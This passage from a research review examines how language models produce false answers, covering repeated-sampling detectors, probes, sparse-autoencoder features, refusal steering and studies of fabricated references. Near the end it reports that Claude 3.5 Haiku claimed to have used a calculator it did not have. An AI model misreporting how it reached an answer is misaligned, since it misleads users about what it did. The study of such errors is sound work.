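Lucky guesses are a harder problem. Suppose a model knows nothing about a trial except that drugs of this type come in ten common doses, and it picks one at random each time. Each try has a 10% chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over ten independent tries and 96% over thirty. Kim's rule would classify most of these blind guesses as knowledge. Simhi's rule, which requires six correct answers out of six, would accept one in a million.

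Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable, which rules out leaked hints but not lucky guesses. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, because for the typical error classed as made despite knowledge, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of wordings and Llama on 13%. Many trivia answers are names, which are hard to guess correctly. Doses, years and counts are much easier to guess, and near-misses often involve them. A researcher who applied the rule to a drug database would do well to require more than one correct answer before concluding that the model knows a fact.

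After labeling the errors, Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. Among the errors they flagged, these seven corrected 29.5% of those the model made despite having the knowledge and 3.9% of those caused by missing knowledge. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge made much progress on errors from missing knowledge, and they corrected only about 20%. This is far less than one might expect, since such methods should supply the missing facts, but Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often didn't contain them.

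Detection differed less between the two groups. When the model was not invited to abstain, the seven methods missed about a third of the confident errors in both groups. When it was invited to, they missed half of the few remaining errors from missing knowledge, although individual methods varied enormously. The methods gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had admitted doubt. A method can therefore look good at finding hallucinations by flagging answers in which the model has already expressed doubt.

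### Does the test assume its own result?

Kim and colleagues define one group of errors as those that persist after rewording, so their finding that most methods can't fix these errors sounds true by definition.

They answer the objection in two ways. First, the methods under test received only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. Second, the gap also appears for methods that don't involve rewording, such as those that read the model's internal states or change how it selects tokens. They conclude that the labels predict which interventions will succeed rather than restating their own definition.

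This answers the simplest version of the objection, but not a subtler one. Almost any method that disturbs the model's computation gives it another chance to answer. For errors despite knowledge, a new attempt is by definition sometimes right, while in the other group none of the tested attempts was. A method that only re-asked each question in a random wording from the test set would therefore succeed 13% to 17% of the time on a typical error despite knowledge, and never on the other group. This built-in gap is already a large part of the difference between 29.5% and 3.9%, so the result has to be judged against it.

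A more convincing test would use very different methods to sort the errors and to treat them. The *HACK* experiments come closer to this with a technique called steering. Simhi and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over wrong answers, did the same for correct answers, and added the difference to the activations while the model was answering. This leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies no facts. On TriviaQA, steering repaired 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite having the knowledge, and 5% to 7% of the errors from missing knowledge. The gap is narrower than with the corrective prompt. Simhi and colleagues reason that steering can succeed only if the model has the knowledge. If so, the model must have known the answers in that 5% to 7% of cases, and the six-answer test failed to detect it.

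Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence of this kind, because their test of whether a model has stored a fact is so different from the remedy. They counted a fact as stored if the model could use it to complete a Wikipedia passage without reasoning. Then they asked a question without the passage and let the model reason. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. None of the questions needed several steps of inference, so the model was probably recalling the answer rather than deducing it.

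The distinction therefore helps a developer predict which errors simple remedies will fix. It is less clear whether the distinction separates two kinds of error, because a fact that a model can complete from an article may just be one that it learned better. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum and study only its two ends, and a difference in degree between those ends would produce every result above.

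### Measuring how much the answers vary

Re-asking has a more practical use as well. It can flag a doubtful answer when nobody has the right one to hand. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
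2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "45 mg a day" and "The daily dose was 45 mg" go into one group.
3. Work out the share p of answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. This is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they scatter.

Suppose the doctor's assistant answers 45 mg five times, 40 mg three times and 50 mg twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. Other patterns give other values:

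| Ten answers to "What was the daily dose?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 45 mg five times, 40 mg three times, 50 mg twice | 1.03 |
| 40 mg nine times, 45 mg once | 0.33 |
| 40 mg ten times (always wrong) | 0 |
| 45 mg ten times (always right) | 0 |

The method should flag the first row, even for an error of only 5 mg, because it measures how much the answers vary, not how far they are from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which differs by one letter.

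They tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while three alternatives, including the same calculation without grouping answers by meaning, scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The grouping can separate answers that are compatible. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method treated the two dates as a disagreement.

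The method needs an extra step for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people, broke these into 150 separate claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the model those questions afresh and measured how much its answers varied. The doctor's report would need the same treatment, with one set of questions for the dose and another for the number of participants.

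Semantic entropy is good at warning of errors but poor at identifying their cause. A model that has weakly learned the correct dose and a model that picks among common doses can produce the same ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects errors "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", but under the rule of Kim and colleagues, one correct answer among the ten is a sign of knowledge. Either could be right about a particular case.

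### Errors that don't vary

The bottom two rows of the table show that the method misses errors the model repeats every time. A model that always answers 40 mg gets the same perfect score as one that always answers 45 mg. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their claims, attributing them to other causes, such as false statements in the training text.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect of this exclusion. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. It can do worse than guessing because correct answers occasionally vary, while self-consistent errors, by definition, hardly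 do.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. This is the more worrying result because, if the trend continues, re-asking will miss a growing share of the errors that remain in better models. These models date from 2024, however, and the trend may not extend to current systems.

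*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between repeated samples was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. More than 68% of one class of errors by instruction-tuned models appeared in all ten samples.

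Whether a model's errors are steady or wavering doesn't reliably show whether it knows the right answer, so certainty and knowledge have to be tested separately. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that in 10% to 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues found a similar range, 9% to 43%, in *HACK*. A model can therefore have the right answer in its weights, give it under one prompt, and state a wrong one with high confidence under another.

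Nobody has yet explained the steady errors. Tan and colleagues mention two possible causes, widespread misconceptions in the training text and biases from fine-tuning, but test neither. One of their results is some evidence against the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Models that had absorbed the same popular myths should agree more often than that, although the Llama model is five times larger and may know more. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes the errors to fine-tuning, arguing that instruction-tuned models settle on stable false answers.

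Whatever the cause, the small overlap suggests that a second model can help detect errors the first keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and combined probes on the activations of both models. This raised the detection score for self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88.

### What a detector can see in the text alone

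The doctor has only one copy of the report and may not be able to query the model again. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, asks how much a program can determine from a question and a single answer.

The approach uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and so gives it a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Developers train encoders to place sentences with similar topics and wording close together. Marín takes the direction that leads from a question to its answer and compares it with the average direction for question-answer pairs known to be correct. Invented content should bring in foreign vocabulary and push the answer off course. A near-miss should not. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both large Australian cities that fit the question equally well, and nothing in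 an encoder's training separates the true one from the false one. (The example illustrates the prediction; Marín did not measure it.)

To test the idea, Marín collected 212 questions from nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. Each had a verified answer and a false one of similar length that a non-expert had written from memory. Detection, which would be 50% by chance, reached 87.8% in fields where answers explain how something works and 56.9% in fields where answers follow a fixed template.

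Two of the false answers show why. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described a process that corrects protein folding. Terms such as "chaperones" and "refolding" come from a different part of biology, and they moved the answer away from the true one. When asked what the GROUP BY command does in a database, the writer claimed that it splits a query across several machines. This is just as wrong, but the answer has the same structure as the correct one, with the name of a command followed by what it does and when to use it.

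The GROUP BY answer also shows that inventions are not always easier to detect than near-misses. The writer made up the whole mechanism, yet the answer was still hard to detect. Borrowed vocabulary gives a false answer away, but an invention that keeps to the usual form doesn't need to borrow any. The Larsen reference has a common surname, a title containing the drug's name, a journal and a year, so it would probably be hard to distinguish from real references, although Marín did not test citations.

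The prediction held up well for near-misses. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, each with a true answer and a popular misconception expressed in similar words. Marín's measure scored an AUROC of 0.535 on it, indistinguishable from chance. A simpler measure, the answer's closeness to the question, scored 0.365, meaning the misconceptions tended to be closer to the question than the true answers were. One trained classifier reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged.

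Style also inflates results on other benchmarks, many of which contain falsehoods that researchers asked a model to write. Comparing positions identified 88% to 97% of the false answers on one of these, HaluEval, but only 69% to 78% on the answers written from memory. High scores on falsehoods written on request are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on the errors that models make unprompted.

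One English speaker wrote all 212 false answers, so that person's habits may have shaped the results, and a second writer's answers might produce quite different figures. The experiment also cannot show why models err, since a human wrote the errors. Using real model errors would not change that, because an encoder receives only the finished sentence and gives it the same position whatever caused the error.

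## Interpretability studies of failed recall and the decision to answer

Researchers with access to a model's weights can trace the computation that produced a false answer, which a detector can't do from the output text alone. They have mainly studied how a model retrieves a fact and what makes it answer instead of abstaining. If subtle errors, such as a wrong dose, and fabrications, such as an invented paper, arise at different stages, that would be better evidence of separate causes than anything in the wording of the answers.

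### Reading and changing activations

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and update these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward block processes each token separately, adding much of what the model has learned about it. The model computes next-token probabilities from the last token's list after the final layer.

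Researchers study activations with three main tools:

- A probe can show that the activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call the entries features and work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it. Each feature is also a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that they can add to an activation or remove from it.
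- An intervention changes an activation while the model is running, for instance by adding a direction or copying in a value from another run. Of the three tools, only this one tests cause and effect. A big enough push can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with its normal working, so careful studies compare the result with a random push of the same size.

### Two points at which recall can fail

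When a transformer correctly completes "The capital city of France is", it does so in roughly two steps. In the lower layers, feedforward blocks gather facts about France at the name's last token. In the upper layers, attention heads select the relevant fact and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model writes "Paris".

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied which step fails when a model answers incorrectly. They built about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions and tested three models with 6 to 7 billion weights. To see what information was available in the lower layers, they converted each layer's feedforward output into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They counted the right answer as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer.

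They call an error an enrichment error if the right answer never reached the upper layers, and an extraction error if it did but the model still gave another answer. In the doctor's report, an enrichment error would mean the lower layers retrieved almost nothing about the trial. An extraction error would mean they retrieved 45 mg along with other doses, and the upper layers selected 40 mg.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
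|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, as a share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, as a share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

These shares are less reliable than they look. Llama-2 has 32 layers, so the right answer has 32 chances to reach the top 1%. If each layer ranked tokens at random, independently of the others, any given token would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28). In some extraction errors, the model may therefore never have had the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes so many enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge, yet it answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia. The ranking method may work less well on GPT-J. They acknowledge that the method only approximates what a layer contains, especially early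 in the network.

An intervention gives better evidence that the two failures are real. The team added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the cases in which this made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped individual components between the noisy and original runs to find which ones caused the change. These were mostly feedforward blocks in the lower layers for enrichment errors, and mostly attention heads in the upper layers for extraction errors.

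Enrichment errors also persisted under the noise more often than extraction errors did, 86% of the time against 45%. A small disturbance can therefore often correct an extraction error, much as rewording a question can correct errors that models make despite knowing the answer. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but their table gives these errors a lower entropy than extraction errors (4.54 against 4.76), which indicates greater certainty.

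### Wrong answers that resemble successful recall

Later work supports the written claim about uncertainty more than it supports the table. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B by how much each answer depended on the subject of the question. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. They called an error associated if the probabilities moved more than they did on average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

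If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it is probably making an associated error, because Obama and Chicago appear together so often in its training text. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person, it may be making an unassociated error, in which it barely uses the person's name. The models spread probability across many candidate answers when they made unassociated errors, and concentrated it on a few when they made associated errors or answered correctly.

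Cheang and colleagues then tested whether probes could separate each kind of error from correct answers. Probes on the last token's activations had an AUROC of 0.93 for LLaMA's unassociated errors but only 0.69 for its associated ones. For Mistral, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. They conclude that the activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. Training LLaMA to refuse was also less effective for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones and 29.5% of the questions it used to get right, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

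This contrast is partly built into the labels, since an unassociated error is defined as one where the subject has little influence on the answer. The researchers checked the pattern by corrupting activations at the subject and at the end of the prompt, which the labelling had not used, and associated errors still behaved like correct answers.

In both studies, errors differed in how much they drew on stored associations, but the two similar classifications divide errors in different proportions. Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's errors, whereas associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's. The studies used different models, questions and thresholds. Cheang's threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers would themselves fall below it.

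Associated errors are also a plausible source of the steady errors that repeated sampling misses. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods performed poorly on them too. This need not conflict with the fragility of extraction errors, because a misleading association that persists when the question is repeated can still be weakened by noise in the subject's tokens.

### Recognising a name

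None of this explains why a model with nothing to recall answers anyway. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking two versions of Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

Some sparse autoencoder features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name tested. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the made-up title "20 Angry Men".

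The features also affect whether the model answers or refuses. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

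The autoencoders had been trained on Gemma before chat fine-tuning, so the recognition features were present before then. Fine-tuning seems to have connected them to refusal. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made the attention heads that extract facts attend less to the name, which shows that these features affect recall too. The decision to answer and the recall of facts are therefore linked, even if studying them separately is useful.

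A model that detects an unfamiliar name doesn't always refuse to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in the model's activations that perfectly separated fake from real entities, yet pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model had already assigned about 99% probability to "Nor", the beginning of the name, by layer 25. A mechanism that copies the name into the answer had outweighed the much smaller detection signal.

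### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The clearest example of recognition going wrong comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Researchers mapped which features drove which others as it responded to particular prompts, and then tested the map with interventions. The mechanism they found works like this:

1. Any message in the format of a user talking to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
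2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

Haiku declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar. When researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named sports more or less at random, including chess. For Michael Jordan, those features were active without intervention, and the model answered "Basketball".

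The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it responded that it could not confidently name one.

Karpathy's name had activated some of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these shared features were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the shared features strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. Recognising the author had been enough to prevent a refusal, as if Haiku could also recall his papers. With the refusal blocked, a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess.

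This error is a near-miss, since the paper exists and only the author is wrong. But the same failure could presumably have produced an invented reference if no famous paper had been available, which makes it hard to assign one internal cause to near-misses and another to inventions. It is also unclear how well the example fits the Larsen paper, because the doctor never mentioned Larsen. Perhaps the drug's name was familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, but the Haiku experiments did not test requests of that kind.

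This account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

### A few neurons linked to many false answers

If one mechanism caused most false answers, it might leave a common trace inside the model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such a trace in individual neurons, the units of the model's feedforward blocks. For training, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly in all ten, without ever abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words containing the answer.

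Gao and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect false answers, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. Depending on the model, it used between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. They call the neurons that counted towards "false" H-Neurons, where H stands for hallucination, which they define as plausible output that is inaccurate or unsupported.

The table shows how often it correctly labelled new answers, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

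| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
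| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The last column is the best internal evidence for the one-failure view. A classifier trained only on wrong answers to trivia also detected invented answers about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, in which the H-Neurons did worse than random neurons.

However, the classifier may score highly because it is separating answers from refusals, which is presumably easier than separating true answers from false ones. The question of who makes volor pri octacap, for example, has no true answer, so a truthful response has to decline or correct the question. Random neurons reached 80.9% on these questions in Mistral 7B, so the responses must differ in some obvious way.

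Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and help with harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance, and they interpret the neurons as reflecting a tendency to give users what they ask for rather than falsehood itself.

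That could explain why a model gives a dose, a paper or a participant count when it should abstain. It doesn't explain why the model gave a dose of 40 mg rather than 45. The training data also contained only errors that a model repeated ten times out of ten, so the search for H-Neurons left out errors that a model makes only some of the time, many of which it makes despite knowing the answer.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, though only 0.63 on a third set taken from web searches. But the neurons were largely interchangeable. Of the 22 that the classifier selected for Gemma across the three sets, 19 had a close match among the neurons it had not selected. No neuron appeared in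 all three selections. The signal is real but spread over many neurons, and the classifier picks a few of them more or less arbitrarily.

Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model could lose points by abstaining more often, even if it gave fewer false answers. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities.

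### A feature for refusing, but none for being wrong

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared refusals directly with wrong answers. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, was asked 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some covered well-known facts, some obscure ones, and some events after the model's training data ended. It got 235 right, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All the refusals were on questions about recent events.

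Just before the model wrote its first word, a probe could predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points, which is within the noise, for Llama 3.2 3B.

The refusal signal most strongly promoted variants of the token "as", because Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". One sparse autoencoder feature produced this opening. It was active on every refusal, but also on about half of the wrong answers. Kazei searched all 32,768 features for one that marked wrong answers, and found only features for topics, phrasing and answer format.

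Kazei then pushed the activation at the last token of the prompt along the refusal direction, once per question, and let the model continue normally. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind. Push sizes are relative to the typical size of the activation, and a minus sign means a push away from refusal.

| Original response and outcome | −1.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
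| Wrong: now opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong: now really refuses | 10% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal: still refuses | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct: still correct | 93% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

A push of +0.9 along the direction made nearly every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but fewer than a third became actual refusals. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then stated an answer. Forcing the response to start with a refusal phrase, without changing any activations, worked about as well. The direction controls how the response begins, and ordinary text prediction determines the rest. In Gemma, 87% of wrong answers became refusals, but only under a push many times the size of its normal activations. At more moderate strengths, 30% to 40% did.

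Pushing Qwen away from refusal turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers and did not bring out hidden knowledge. However, the refusals all concerned recent events that the model had mostly never read about, so the result is little evidence about facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. Pushing towards refusal at the largest strength turned a third of the correct answers into wrong ones.

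Kazei found no feature for wrong answers, which could have more than one explanation. Kazei's interpretation is that a wrong answer is just what the normal answering process produces when the fact is missing. But Kazei counts every confident wrong answer as a confabulation, so near-misses and pure inventions are grouped together. If they had different internal causes, no single feature would mark them all. The autoencoder also captured only about half of the variation in the activations at one layer, and its developers had trained it on the base version of Qwen, so it could have missed a feature that exists.

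### Whether models refuse or answer by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal. Kazei interprets the Gemma 2 results the same way, although Ferrando and colleagues do not say which behaviour is the default in that model. Kazei finds the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, which attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. The trigger is apparently a sign that the question concerns recent events.

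In both accounts, refusal has its own mechanism, and nothing specifically marks an invented answer. They differ on whether that mechanism is on or off by default. Their evidence also differs. The Haiku study traced features that suppress refusal and intervened on them. Kazei inferred Qwen's default from when the model refuses and from a failed search for a feature of wrong answers, but did not test whether familiar names suppress refusal in Qwen. A more direct comparison would apply the same interventions to both models.

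Still, models differ in how often they refuse. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent-events questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen refused about a third and Gemma fell in between. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often refused when asked about obscure people, while others always produced a confident biography.

Training is the most likely reason. Haiku declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin in conversation, but said that he played pickleball when it continued a text about him without the conversation format. The same weights can therefore produce either default, and fine-tuning seems to have tied refusal to the assistant role. Fine-tuning can also increase fabrication, as in Naboulsi's experiment, where fine-tuned models invented far more references than base models.

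Kazei points to a stage of Llama 3's training to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Llama 3's developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. Kazei reports that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing equivalent. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from the Gemma 2 report about including data that encourages refusals. Gemma may have had a milder version of the same training, which would fit its middling refusal rate.

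Size is a less likely explanation, at least for how well a probe can predict correct answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B improved the prediction by 24.9 points over the question text. The gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. But Llama and Qwen differ in much more than one stage of training. A proper test would train two copies of one base model, one with the refusal examples and one without, and see whether the default changes.

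### Probes that read the question

Kazei's comparisons with question text address a weakness in many probing studies. A probe that predicts when a model will answer incorrectly may have learned only which questions are hard. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after training, the year in the question is usually enough to predict whether the model will be right. The probe can read that year from the model's activations, and its accuracy can then be mistaken for evidence of self-knowledge in the model.

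To check for this, Kazei trained simple classifiers on the question's words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty. On the main question set, Qwen's activations improved predictions of correctness by no more than about 3 points over the best of these classifiers. On obscure questions alone, they made predictions 2.5 points worse. The prediction of refusals passed the same check, so it is better evidence about the model's internal state.

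In the study of associated errors, a probe detected unassociated errors in LLaMA-3-8B with an AUROC of 0.93, but views of the subject's Wikipedia page gave 0.87 without any access to the model. Much of the probe's success may therefore have come from detecting obscure subjects, which are harder for the model. For associated errors, page views scored 0.48, about chance, so the probe's score of 0.69, though low, is harder to attribute to obscurity.

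Testing a probe on new kinds of questions is another useful check, and many probes fail it. In *DECK* (2026), a probe on Llama 3 8B scored 0.70 to 0.74 on held-out trivia questions, but on another question set it failed at two of the four layers tested and was only weakly useful at the others. When moved between question sets, Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs.

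Answer text can leak into the activations as well. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that four of six popular test sets put both the true and the false answer into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without looking inside a model. High scores on such tests are therefore very weak evidence that a model internally registers its own errors.

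Two kinds of trained probe still scored about 0.91 when models wrote their own answers to questions from several fields. This is encouraging because some of the models were far larger than Qwen3-1.7B. But on RAGTruth, where a model writes from retrieved documents and experts mark the unsupported parts, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not separate near-misses from inventions, so their results don't show whether a probe could distinguish them.

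Most of the detailed work on mechanisms uses models with 2 to 9 billion weights and questions whose answers are a name or a few words. The recall studies mostly tested recall of people, places and other names, so it is a guess that recalling a dose involves the same two steps. The invented tool result is even less like the cases studied, because the model doesn't need to recall anything to report an empty record. The RAGTruth result suggests that a probe that works well on trivia may miss the 312 participants. In one small related case, Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation inside the model.

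## Experiments on references that models generate

A reference is easier to check than most of what a model writes. The work either exists or it doesn't, and anyone can compare the authors, title and year with a catalogue. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of chatbots on medical questions, distinguishes three failures:

- The work doesn't exist, like the Larsen paper.
- The work exists, but a detail such as the lead author or the year is wrong (a near-miss).
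- The work exists, but the text credits it with something it doesn't report.

Most experiments measure inventions and wrong details, and few check whether the cited work supports the claim.

### Inventions and near-misses counted separately

In an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) distinguished fabricated references from erroneous references to real works. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 subjects, then searched for all 636 works cited. They found errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24% of GPT-4's. The table shows these errors as shares of all references.

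| Share of all references | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Work doesn't exist | 55% | 18% |
| Real work, wrong details | 20% | 20% |
| Fully correct | 26% | 62% |

GPT-4 invented far fewer works, but its share of near-misses was the same. Perhaps some inventions became near-misses with the better model, and about as many near-misses became correct references. That would fit a single scale of knowledge with inventions at the bottom, but we can't tell from these totals which references changed category.

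The invented references also contained many accurate details. Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that doesn't exist. In references to real works, the most common errors were in the numbers. GPT-4 gave the wrong year for 16% of these works and the wrong title for 3%. For older works, the models often gave the date of online posting instead of the original publication date.

The low error rates for titles and authors depend on how Walters and Wilder counted invented works. They accepted a work as real only if both its title and its authors roughly matched. Suppose the doctor's assistant had given the title of a real trial report but named Larsen as its author. Walters and Wilder would count this reference as invented. A study that compared only titles would count it as valid, and one that scored each detail separately would count one error. Rates from studies with different rules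 are therefore hard to compare.

### Rates in newer models

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the title-only rule. They asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. The share with no matching title ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5.

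Xu and colleagues required models to list an exact number of references and forbade them to return an empty list or apologize. A model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers but had to list ten could comply only by repeating references, including off-topic papers or inventing some. The results therefore show what models do when they can't abstain, which Xu and colleagues describe as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of everyday rates.

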